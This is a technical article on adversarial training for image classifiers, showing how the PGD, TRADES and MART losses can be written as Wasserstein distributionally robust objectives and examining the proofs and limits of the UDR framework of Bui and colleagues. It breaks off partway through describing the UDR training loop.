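# Adversarial training losses as Wasserstein robust objectives

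## Adversarial training and Wasserstein robust optimization

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes deliberately chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. During training, an algorithm looks for a small change to each training input that raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier then learns from the changed input. Most of the research concerns images, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted label.

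Wasserstein robust optimization trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one, where the distance measures how much probability mass has to move and how far. It is related to adversarial training because changing every training image a little also moves the data distribution a little. Researchers have used this connection to write several well-known adversarial training losses as cases of one Wasserstein problem, and then to build new losses by relaxing parts of that problem, though correct mathematics does not guarantee that the new losses work better.

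### Classifiers, perturbations and PGD

A neural-network classifier with parameters θ takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and computes one number $z_k$, a logit, for each of K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k(x) = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. If y is the correct label, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

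$$CE(p(x), y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

which is zero when the correct class gets probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability vectors with each other, with no label involved:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q are equal, and it depends on the order of its arguments. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p‖q) is about 0.37 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.51.

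An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε may change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, which lets each pixel intensity rise or fall by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. $B_\epsilon(x)$ denotes the set of images within ℓ∞ distance ε of x.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches that set for an image with high loss. One step is

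$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x CE(p(x^t), y)\big).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of that range. The attack is called gradient descent because it descends on the negative loss, which raises the loss itself. For CIFAR-10, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point in the set and took 7 steps of 2 levels each, with a radius of 8 levels.

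PGD is a local search on a loss function with many local maxima, so it is not guaranteed to find the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that the loss PGD finds is a fair substitute for the true maximum. They did not rule out much higher, isolated maxima that gradient methods rarely reach.

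### Three training losses

PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, minimizes the cross-entropy at the worst nearby image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} CE(p(x'), y)\Big].$$

The loss is low only when the model gives the correct label a high probability everywhere within the radius, and it has no separate term for the clean image. Training alternates between a PGD search for x′ and a gradient step on θ with x′ as the training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation when the function is smooth and the maximizer is exact. Training ReLU networks with PGD meets neither condition, but the training loss still falls steadily. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

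TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error on perturbed inputs into two parts: the error on clean inputs, and the cases where the classifier gets the clean input right but has a decision boundary within the radius. The loss has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[CE(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} KL\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

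The TRADES loss penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image and changes in the prediction around it. The KL term ignores the label, so it doesn't penalize a wrong prediction that stays constant. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. The search for x′ must start from a small random perturbation of x, because the divergence is at its minimum at x′ = x and its gradient there is zero.

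MART starts from an experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They adversarially trained a small network until it classified 87% of the training images correctly, then retrained it while leaving some images unperturbed. When these were the 13% that the network had misclassified, robustness dropped sharply. When they were an equal number of correctly classified images, it hardly changed. The resulting loss puts more weight on images the model gets wrong:

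$$BCE(p(x'), y) + \beta\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, KL\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

$$BCE(p, y) = -\log p_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\big).$$

BCE here means boosted cross-entropy, not binary cross-entropy; its second term penalizes confidence in the strongest wrong class. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is close to 1 when the model gives the clean image's true label little probability, and close to 0 when the model is confident and right. MART therefore trains the model to classify the perturbed image correctly with some margin, and to keep its predictions stable mainly where it does poorly on the clean image. The perturbed image x′ maximizes plain cross-entropy, but training minimizes the loss above, so MART as published is not a worst-case problem in a single function. Writing it as one would require changing the attack or the loss.

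The order of the arguments in the KL term differs between papers. Wang and colleagues put the clean prediction first, both in their own loss and in their summary of TRADES, and the attack library torchattacks uses the same order. The perturbed prediction comes first in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) and in the main source of the unification, *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022).

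The original paper does not quite settle the order of the arguments. Zhang and colleagues write the term as a general loss L(f(x), f(x′)), use cross-entropy for L in their experiments, and remark that the arguments may be exchanged. They also note that the clean image minimizes the term, with zero gradient. For cross-entropy, this holds in general only if the clean prediction is the target, in which case the loss equals KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) plus the entropy of p(x). The entropy does not depend on x′, so dropping it leaves the attack unchanged. This favours the clean-first order, which we use from here on. The clean-first order penalizes a perturbed prediction that gives low probability to a class the clean prediction favoured, whereas the perturbed-first order penalizes confidence in a class the clean prediction had nearly ruled out. The Wasserstein derivation works with either order.

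### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Since an attack can miss adversarial examples, this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

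PGD can be a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network's logits are very large, the true-class probability $p_y$ rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to step. For one published defence, dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

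Their remedy is AutoAttack, four attacks in sequence, each run on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- PGD on the cross-entropy, with step sizes that adjust automatically;
- the same search on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients.

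Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the radius at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and also lists the result of any other attack that does better than AutoAttack. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, randomness in their predictions, or an optimization loop at prediction time, since these features tend to defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

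In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 models on that CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. Clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. Much of the spread in robustness reflects larger networks and extra training data, so a comparison between losses means little unless network size and training data are held fixed. AutoAttack limits the perturbation of each image separately, so a model trained against an adversary with only an average limit is tested under a somewhat different constraint from the one used in training.

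### Moving a whole distribution

PGD training, TRADES and MART all perturb images one at a time. The Wasserstein view starts from the data distribution P over labelled examples z = (x, y). In practice, P is the training set with equal mass on each example.

A transport cost c(z′, z) is the price of moving one unit of mass from z to z′. It is never negative, and staying put is free. To turn P into another distribution Q, one needs a plan for which mass goes where. A coupling π is such a plan: a joint distribution of original points z and moved points z′, with P as the distribution of z and Q as that of z′. It may split the mass at one point among several destinations. The optimal-transport distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan,

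$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(z', z)\big].$$

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so every plan with a finite cost moves only the inputs. They also explain why the Wasserstein distance suits the problem better than KL and similar divergences. Those divergences are useful for reweighting examples already in the data, whereas a Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains distributions on images that nobody has collected, such as adversarial examples.

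The Wasserstein robust objective is then

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q:\, W_c(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[f_\theta(z')\big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is a loss and ρ is the transport budget. The budget limits an average. An adversary may leave most images alone and spend everything on the few where spending pays best.

A search over all distributions near P looks hopeless, but a duality formula reduces it to a search around each data point and a single number λ:

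$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(z')] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z') - \lambda c(z', z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Half of this takes one line. Pick any plan with average cost at most ρ and any λ ≥ 0, then subtract and add λc:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z')] = \mathbb{E}[f(z') - \lambda c(z',z)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[c(z',z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\{f(z') - \lambda c(z',z)\}\Big] + \lambda\rho.$$

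Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, and the infimum over λ is the tightest of these bounds. It is harder to prove that the tightest bound is exact. Sinha and colleagues state this result for continuous losses and costs. Bui and colleagues quote a version that requires only lower semi-continuity of the cost, which allows some discontinuous costs.

The multiplier λ penalizes each unit of transport. Once λ is fixed, the adversary can treat each data point separately, moving its mass as long as the extra loss exceeds λ times the extra transport. Average transport exceeds the budget ρ if λ is too low and falls below it if λ is too high. In ordinary cases, the minimizing λ makes average transport equal to ρ.

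In a small example, two data points have equal mass, and the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance at the first and by 3 at the second. The transport cost is squared distance. For a multiplier λ, the adversary's best moves are 1/(2λ) and 3/(2λ), for an average cost of 1.25/λ². A budget of 1.25 gives λ = 1, moves of 0.5 and 1.5, and an average rise in loss of 2.5. The right-hand side of the formula gives the same value, with 1.25 from λρ and 1.25 from the average net gain. If each point instead had its own limit of 1.25, both would move about 1.12 and the loss would rise by about 2.24 on average, so the adversary is stronger when the points share the budget.

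Symbols need care, because papers in this area use the same letters for different things.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Radius: largest change to any one input | ε | Bui and colleagues also write ε for the transport budget |
| Transport budget | ρ | In Mądry and colleagues, ρ(θ) is the expected adversarial loss and δ the perturbation |
| Multiplier on transport cost | λ | γ in Sinha and colleagues |
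| Coupling | π | γ in Bui and colleagues, M in Sinha and colleagues |
| Weight on the robustness term | β | 1/λ in Zhang and colleagues, λ in Wang and colleagues |
| Temperature of entropic regularization | η | A step size in Zhang and colleagues and in Croce and Hein |

### The precursors of 2017 and 2018

In their 2017 workshop paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka proved that an adversary with a Wasserstein budget is at least as strong as one that moves each input within a matching radius. The two are equally strong in the limiting case where the Wasserstein distance counts only the largest move. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, however, ordinary multi-step adversarial training still did best against a multi-step attack.

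Sinha and colleagues (2018) fixed λ in advance and let it determine the budget. If the loss is smooth in the input and λ is large enough, the objective being maximized around each data point has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the true worst case. But a large λ means a small budget, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate perturbations.

Their objective also computes the loss from the moved example alone. PGD training has this form, but TRADES and MART do not, because both compare p(x′) with p(x), and a distribution of moved points does not show where each point started. Bui and colleagues solved this problem by adding to each example a second copy of its image that must stay fixed.

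## How PGD, TRADES and MART follow from one Wasserstein objective

Bui and colleagues fit TRADES into a Wasserstein objective by storing the original image inside each data point and assigning an infinite transport cost to changing it. They then write the hard limit on each perturbation as a transport cost, which reduces the Wasserstein robust objective to the PGD, TRADES and MART losses. The proof is short and works for almost any loss, which limits what we can learn from it about these three.

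### A second copy of every image

Each labelled example (x, y) becomes a triple z = (x, x, y). The adversary can turn it into z′ = (x′, x″, y′), where x′ is the moving copy of the image and x″ is the fixed copy. The transport cost is

$$c(z', z) = \begin{cases} d(x', x) & \text{if } x'' = x \text{ and } y' = y,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where d is an ordinary distance between images, here the ℓ∞ distance. Let $P_\Delta$ denote the data distribution written as triples.

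A plan that changes the fixed copy or the label for any positive share of the mass has infinite average cost, so any plan within a finite budget has x″ = x and y′ = y with probability one. A distribution Q of triples therefore records where each piece of mass is, where it started and what its label is.

This makes the optimal-transport distance much simpler than usual. Normally one has to search for the cheapest plan between two distributions. With triples there is nothing to search for, because the fixed copy and the label in z′ already identify the starting point. At most one plan has finite cost, and when it exists the distance is just an average,

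$$W_c(P_\Delta, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[d(x', x'')\big].$$

The adversary chooses where to move the mass of each image, and the average distance moved must stay within a budget. The Wasserstein distance between the original and moved images is then also within the budget, because it is the smallest average distance over all plans that move one distribution to the other.

A risk function $g_\theta(x', x, y)$ is a loss that may depend on the moving copy, the fixed copy and the label. The Wasserstein robust objective has the same form as before, with triples in place of pairs, and the duality formula gives

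$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P_\Delta,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[g_\theta(x', x'', y')] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\{g_\theta(x',x,y) - \lambda d(x',x)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

On the right-hand side, the adversary searches only over x′ because, for any positive λ, changing the fixed copy or the label incurs an infinite penalty.

### The risk functions

Bui and colleagues define one risk function for each training loss, and name the resulting framework unified distributional robustness (UDR).

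| Variant | Risk function g(x′, x, y) |
|---|---|
| UDR-PGD | $CE(p(x), y) + \beta\, CE(p(x'), y)$ |
| UDR-TRADES | $CE(p(x), y) + \beta\, KL(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))$ |
| UDR-MART | $BCE(p(x), y) + \beta\,(1 - p_y(x))\, KL(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))$ |

The table keeps the clean-first order of the KL arguments.

Suppose for a moment that the adversary may choose any x′ within the radius ε of x. The clean term in the TRADES risk function does not involve x′, so it comes out of the maximization:

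$$\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} g(x',x,y) = CE(p(x),y) + \beta \sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} KL\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Averaged over the data, this is the TRADES loss. The original PGD training loss uses g = CE(p(x′), y), which doesn't depend on the fixed copy.

The remaining difficulty is the radius. A transport budget limits the average move, whereas PGD training, TRADES and MART limit every move separately.

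### The capped cost and Theorem 1

Bui and colleagues put the radius into the cost. The capped cost equals the ordinary distance inside the radius and is infinite outside it:

$$d_\epsilon(x', x) = \begin{cases} d(x',x) & \text{if } d(x',x)\le\epsilon,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They also set the transport budget equal to the radius, ρ = ε. Their Theorem 1 states that the dual objective then equals the average of the separate worst cases:

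$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\{g(x',x,y)-\lambda d_\epsilon(x',x)\}\Big]\Big\} = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} g(x',x,y)\Big].$$

To prove it, write D(λ) for the expression in the outer braces and V for the right-hand side. Take any λ > 0. A point x′ outside the ball contributes minus infinity to the supremum, so only points inside the ball matter. For those points the distance lies between 0 and ε, and therefore

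$$g(x',x,y) \;\le\; g(x',x,y) + \lambda\big(\epsilon - d(x',x)\big) \;\le\; g(x',x,y) + \lambda\epsilon.$$

Taking the supremum over the ball and then the average over the data gives

$$V \le D(\lambda) \le V + \lambda\epsilon \qquad \text{for every } \lambda>0.$$

The left inequality keeps the dual objective at or above V for every positive λ, and the right one makes it approach V as λ falls to 0. So the infimum over positive λ is V. Bui and colleagues prove the limit with a longer argument about uniform convergence on the ball, but the bound λε is enough.

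At λ = 0, the penalty for leaving the ball is zero times infinity, so its value depends on convention. Bui and colleagues count it as zero. Leaving the ball then carries no penalty, and D(0) is the worst loss over all images, which is at least V. The infimum of D is still V, but in general D only approaches it as λ falls to 0. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, count the product as infinity, so images must stay in the ball and D(0) is exactly V.

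The two objectives are equal for every setting of the network's parameters θ, so minimizing one also minimizes the other. This is a stronger relation than a bound or an approximation.

### Why the budget never matters

Theorem 1 can also be explained without λ. Under the capped cost, a plan with finite average cost moves no mass further than ε, except on a set of probability zero. The average move is therefore also at most ε, so a budget of ε adds no restriction beyond the cap.

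When the transport budget does not bind, the adversary can move each image independently to the worst point in its own ball, as PGD training and TRADES already assume. Only the cap on each image's perturbation limits the attack. The multiplier λ is the amount the worst-case loss would rise per extra unit of average transport allowed. Here a larger budget would not raise the loss, so λ is zero.

Bui and colleagues require the transport distance to be strictly less than ε, but the supremum is the same as if it could equal ε. The strict inequality excludes an attack that moves every image by exactly ε, and PGD attacks do tend to use the whole radius. In the paper's CIFAR-10 measurements, the average ℓ∞ size of a PGD perturbation was 0.031, which is 8/255 after rounding. However, the adversary can leave an arbitrarily small share of the mass in place and move the rest, which brings the average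 distance below ε and barely changes the expected loss.

The derivation doesn't use any property of cross-entropy or KL divergence. Wang and colleagues' comparison of adversarial training methods includes several other losses, such as clean logit pairing, which adds the squared distance between the outputs on x and x′ to the clean cross-entropy. If g includes that penalty and the adversary maximizes it, Theorem 1 produces another "special case" of the Wasserstein objective. The theorem would apply equally well to a risk function that is useless for training, such as the average brightness of x′.

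Any loss that averages separate worst cases over balls of radius ε has this Wasserstein form, so the theorem is not specific to PGD training, TRADES or MART, and it can't explain why one of them should give a more robust classifier than another. Bui and colleagues take the theorem to mean that their versions have a richer capacity than the standard ones. That is true of the wider family, in which one can vary the cost and the budget, but not of the capped problem with ρ = ε, which is the standard problem in different notation. For training, they replace the capped cost with a smoothed one, which changes the objective.

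The budget ρ matters only when it is smaller than the average distance from each image to its own worst-case point. If those points lie well inside their ε-balls, ρ can be somewhat smaller than ε without any effect. But when attacks use the whole radius on nearly every image, almost any reduction of ρ below ε weakens the adversary.

### Two points, with and without a cap

A small example shows how the cap and the budget interact. Two data points have equal mass and both start at 0 on a line. The loss is 3x′ for the first point and x′ for the second. The transport cost is distance, rather than squared distance as in the earlier two-point example.

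| Cap on each move | Average budget ρ | Move of the steep point | Move of the shallow point | Worst average loss | Minimizing λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | any value from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | any value from 1 to 3 |
| none | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With a cap of 1 and a budget of 1, both points move to the edge of their balls and the average loss is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Theorem 1 covers this case. Raising the budget to 10 would not change the points' positions or the loss.

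If the budget is 0.5, the adversary can't make both moves. Moving the steep point, which holds half of the mass, by 1 uses the whole budget and raises the average loss by 1.5. Using the budget on the shallow point instead would raise it by only 0.5. The worst average is now 1.5, while the average of the separate worst cases is still 2, so the equality in Theorem 1 fails.

Without a cap, the adversary uses the entire budget to move the steep point by 2. The average loss is then 3, more than any adversary limited to moves of 1 could achieve. Lowering the budget while keeping the cap makes the adversary weaker than the one in PGD training, but removing the cap at the same numerical budget can make it stronger, so calling both changes a "relaxation" would be misleading.

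The last column follows from the dual. With a cap of 1, each point moves the full distance if its slope exceeds λ and stays put if its slope is below λ, so for λ > 0

$$D(\lambda) = \lambda\rho + \tfrac12\max(3-\lambda,\,0) + \tfrac12\max(1-\lambda,\,0).$$

For ρ = 1 this equals 2 for every positive λ up to 1, and then it rises. (Including λ = 0 in the table assumes that the cap still applies there.) For ρ = 0.5 it falls to 1.5 at λ = 1, stays there until λ = 3 and then rises. Without a cap, moving the steep point farther away gives an unlimited net gain for any λ below 3, so λ = 3 is the smallest value that gives a finite bound.

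### Infinite costs and Theorem 2

Theorem 1 concerns the dual objective, the one that contains λ. Connecting this objective with a worst case over distributions requires the duality formula to hold for the capped cost. Bui and colleagues use the duality theorem from Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), which they say applies only to finite costs. Their main text describes the requirement as a bounded cost, but this is stricter than necessary, because squared distance on a line is unbounded yet finite between any two points. Blanchet's (2017) lecture slides on the theory allow nonnegative, finite costs, which include squared distance but not the capped cost.

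Theorem 2 of Bui and colleagues extends duality to the capped cost, on the assumption that g never exceeds some number L. With one repair, which I mark below, and a loss that is never negative, the argument goes like this:

1. Replace the infinite charge for moves beyond ε with a large finite charge n.
2. An adversary with an average budget of ε can now send some mass out of the ball. Each unit costs n, so the share it sends out must be less than ε/n.
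3. That share adds less than Lε/n to the expected loss. Sending it back to its starting point therefore reduces the loss very little, and the resulting plan respects the cap.
4. As n grows, the worst-case loss under the finite charge approaches the worst-case loss under the cap. The same limit in the dual objective gives the duality formula for the capped cost.

The third step needs the bound L. Without it, the step fails for a single point at 0 with loss x′, a cap of 1 and a budget of 1. Under a finite charge n, the adversary can send a share 1/(2n) of the mass to a distance M, which raises the expected loss by M/(2n). The charge beyond the cap is n at any distance, so M can be arbitrarily large. The worst-case loss is therefore infinite for every n, although it is 1 under the true cap. Image classifiers satisfy the boundedness assumption because pixel values lie in a fixed range, so the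 logits of a given continuous network are bounded, and so are its cross-entropy and KL terms.

The repair changes the third step. Bui and colleagues delete the mass outside the ball and scale up the rest, which generally changes the distribution of the fixed copies slightly. Under their own cost function, even a slight change of this kind has infinite cost. Returning the outside mass to its starting point instead avoids the problem. A second gap is that their finite cost n applies only to the moving copy. Changing the label or the fixed copy still has infinite cost, so the theorem for finite costs does not strictly cover that case either.

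Neither gap invalidates the conclusion, because there is a shorter proof for ρ = ε. The slack-budget argument shows that the worst case over distributions is V, at least for a finite training set, where the adversary can pick a nearly worst point for each image. Theorem 1 shows that the dual is also V, so the two are equal. Theorem 2 uses the same ε for the cap and the budget, so this proof covers everything the theorem states for training sets.

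The general duality theorem of Zhang, Yang and Gao is useful when the budget is smaller than the cap, or when there is no cap and only the label and the fixed copy carry infinite costs. It allows any measurable cost from 0 to infinity inclusive, provided that leaving a point in place has zero cost, and the loss need not be bounded above. Its main condition is that choosing a worst point separately for each data point achieves as much as choosing a whole plan. They show that this holds for finite training sets and for the usual distributions on complete separable metric spaces, which include spaces of images.

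Their proof treats the worst-case loss as a function of the budget ρ. This curve never falls, since a larger budget only adds options for the adversary. It is also concave, because the adversary can apply its plan for a small budget to half of the mass and its plan for a large budget to the other half, which gives the average of the two losses at the average of the two budgets. At each point, a concave curve equals the lowest of the straight lines that touch it from above. The line with slope λ is λρ plus the expected supremum in the dual, so minimizing over λ gives the worst-case loss at budget ρ.

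In the two-point example with a cap of 1, three lines are enough:

$$\text{worst average loss} = \min\{\,3\rho,\;\; 1+\rho,\;\; 2\,\}.$$

The adversary first uses its budget on the steep point, where the loss rises by 3 per unit. At ρ = 0.5 that point reaches its cap and the slope drops to 1. At ρ = 1 both points are at their caps, and the curve is flat from there on. In Theorem 1, the budget is the value of ρ where the flat part starts.

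### The same objective as a supremum over couplings

The triple construction adds a fixed copy so that Q can record where each moved image came from. A coupling already records this, so one can drop the second copy and maximize over couplings directly. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, proposed such a form. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

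$$\min_\theta \sup_{\pi\in\Pi_p(P,\delta)} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[J_\theta(x,x',y)\big].$$

The set $\Pi_p(P,\delta)$ contains the couplings π that start from P and satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\pi[d^p]\le\delta^p$, where d is infinite if the label changes. For p = ∞, the condition is that no move exceeds δ, ignoring sets of probability zero. J corresponds to g. To recover TRADES, Bai, He and colleagues take J to be the clean loss plus β times the loss between the network's outputs for x and x′. For p = ∞, the supremum splits into a separate maximization over the ball around each x, as in the original TRADES objective.

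The 2023 version differs only in its constraint. Bai, Jiang and colleagues required the distribution of moved points to lie within a Wasserstein ball around P, but placed no limit on the coupling itself. Taken literally, this allows too many couplings. Suppose the data distribution has one image of a cat and one of a dog, and a coupling swaps them. The swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so its distance from P is zero. Yet the TRADES penalty would compare the prediction for the cat with the prediction for the dog, as if one image were a small perturbation of the other. The 2025 definition averages the distance over the coupling, so it counts the full distance between the two images.

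With that correction, the coupling form and the triple form are equivalent. Only one plan has finite cost under the triple cost, so choosing a distribution of triples amounts to choosing a coupling. The capped cost with ρ ≥ ε corresponds to p = ∞ and δ = ε, and the uncapped distance with budget ρ corresponds to p = 1 and δ = ρ. In the two-point example with δ = 1, the worst average loss is 2 for p = ∞, about 2.24 for p = 2, and 3 for p = 1. Bai, He and colleagues train with p = 2.

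The coupling form makes it easier to see that the 2022 result is a small mathematical step beyond the earlier result of Staib and Jegelka. Their result covered only losses that depend on the moved image x′, and the 2022 result extends this by letting J depend on the original image x as well.

### Where the published methods do not fit

TRADES fits exactly, up to the order of the KL arguments. The other methods that Bui and colleagues list need some adjustment.

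For PGD training the adjustment is minor. The risk function in the table contains a clean term, CE(p(x), y), that the loss of Mądry and colleagues lacks, so a classifier trained on the table's function learns from both clean and perturbed images. Deleting the term does not affect the derivation, and Bui and colleagues delete it in their CIFAR-10 experiments with a larger network, WideResNet, to match the performance reported on RobustBench. The "PGD training" in their smaller-network experiments keeps the term, which matters when comparing it with PGD training elsewhere.

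MART changes more in its UDR version. The published attack maximizes cross-entropy, but the UDR adversary maximizes the KL divergence, because only that part of the risk function depends on x′. In a footnote, Bui and colleagues call this a slight difference. But they also apply the boosted cross-entropy to the clean image, whereas Wang and colleagues apply it to the perturbed one. The UDR version therefore has no term that directly penalizes misclassifying the perturbed image, and it is closer to TRADES with per-example weights than to the original MART.

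One could instead put the full MART loss into g, with the boosted cross-entropy on x′, and let the adversary maximize all of it. Theorem 1 would apply, but the result would not be MART as published, which chooses x′ to maximize cross-entropy. That x′ need not maximize the full loss, so the published loss would be a lower bound on this worst-case version.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that moving the boosted cross-entropy to the clean image may matter more than the change in the attack that the footnote mentions. For images that a network had misclassified, replacing 10-step PGD with a weak single-step attack during retraining hardly changed robustness, while adding a KL term to the training loss improved it significantly. For correctly classified images, the weaker attack tended to reduce robustness. These experiments are indirect evidence because they varied the strength of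 the attack and not the loss it maximizes.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) fits least well. During training it perturbs the network's weights, as well as the inputs, in a direction that raises the loss. Bui and colleagues include AWP among the methods that their framework covers and report results for a UDR version, but they give no risk function for it. The transport cost describes what it costs to move an image or change a label. It contains nothing about changing θ. Nor can one hide the weight perturbation inside g and maximize it separately for each image, because all the images in a training batch share the same perturbed weights. A natural way to write the combination is

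$$\min_\theta \sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\; \sup_{Q:\,W_c(P_\Delta,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[g_{\theta+v}(x',x'',y')\big],$$

where v is the weight perturbation and $\mathcal V$ is the set of perturbations allowed. The inner problem is the Wasserstein objective, and the search over weights is a second adversary placed around it.

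## The learned multiplier and the soft perturbation limit

The capped cost function reproduces the standard training methods exactly, so a method that behaves differently needs a different cost function. UDR uses one that allows perturbations beyond the radius but penalizes them heavily, and it adjusts the multiplier λ during training. Bui and colleagues argue that a learned λ makes the attack on each image depend on the other images. But they report in their appendices that λ falls to zero, where it can't have this effect.

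### A finite price outside the radius

The smoothed cost is

$$\hat d(x', x) = \begin{cases} d(x',x) & \text{if } d(x',x) < \epsilon,\\ \epsilon + \dfrac{d(x',x)-\epsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The smoothed cost increases by 1 per unit of distance inside the radius and by 1/τ per unit outside it. As τ goes to zero, it approaches the capped cost. At τ = 1, it equals the ordinary distance, whatever the radius. Bui and colleagues call τ a temperature, but it is unrelated to the entropic temperature η. They recommend setting τ to twice the attack's step size. On CIFAR-10 this gives τ = 4/255, so the cost increases about 64 times as fast outside the radius as inside it.

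Theorem 1 doesn't cover the smoothed cost. In the earlier two-point example with slopes of 3 and 1, if the radius and the budget are both 1, moving the steep point to its radius uses half the budget. The adversary can use the other half on the shallow point, where each unit of cost raises the loss by 1, or to push the steep point further out, where each unit raises it by 3τ. If τ is below 1/3, the shallow point is better and the worst average loss is 2, the same as under the cap. If τ is between 1/3 and 1, the steep point moves to 1 + τ and the worst average loss is 1.5(1 + τ), which reaches 3 at τ = 1. So a soft limit changes the worst case only if the loss is much steeper at some examples than at others.

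The two costs also differ at λ = 0, where the cap can still hold but the smoothed cost no longer limits the perturbation. In the two-point example, the dual objective is infinite for any λ below 3τ, because it grows without bound as the steep point moves farther away. For images, the dual stays finite because pixel values are bounded, but at λ = 0 it is the average loss when the adversary may replace each image with any image.

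### The training loop

For each batch, UDR perturbs the images, updates λ and then updates the weights.

1. The attack starts from a random point within the radius and takes k steps, 10 on CIFAR-10. Each step pushes the image in the direction that raises the risk function g and then pulls it back toward the original:

$$\tilde x = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'} g(x^t, x, y), \qquad x^{t+1} = \tilde x - \alpha\lambda\,\nabla_{x'} \hat d(\tilde x, x).$$

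2. The multiplier moves according to the average cost over the N images in the batch, where $x_i^a$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$ and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a learning rate:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha_\lambda\Big(\epsilon - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \hat d(x_i^a, x_i)\Big).$$

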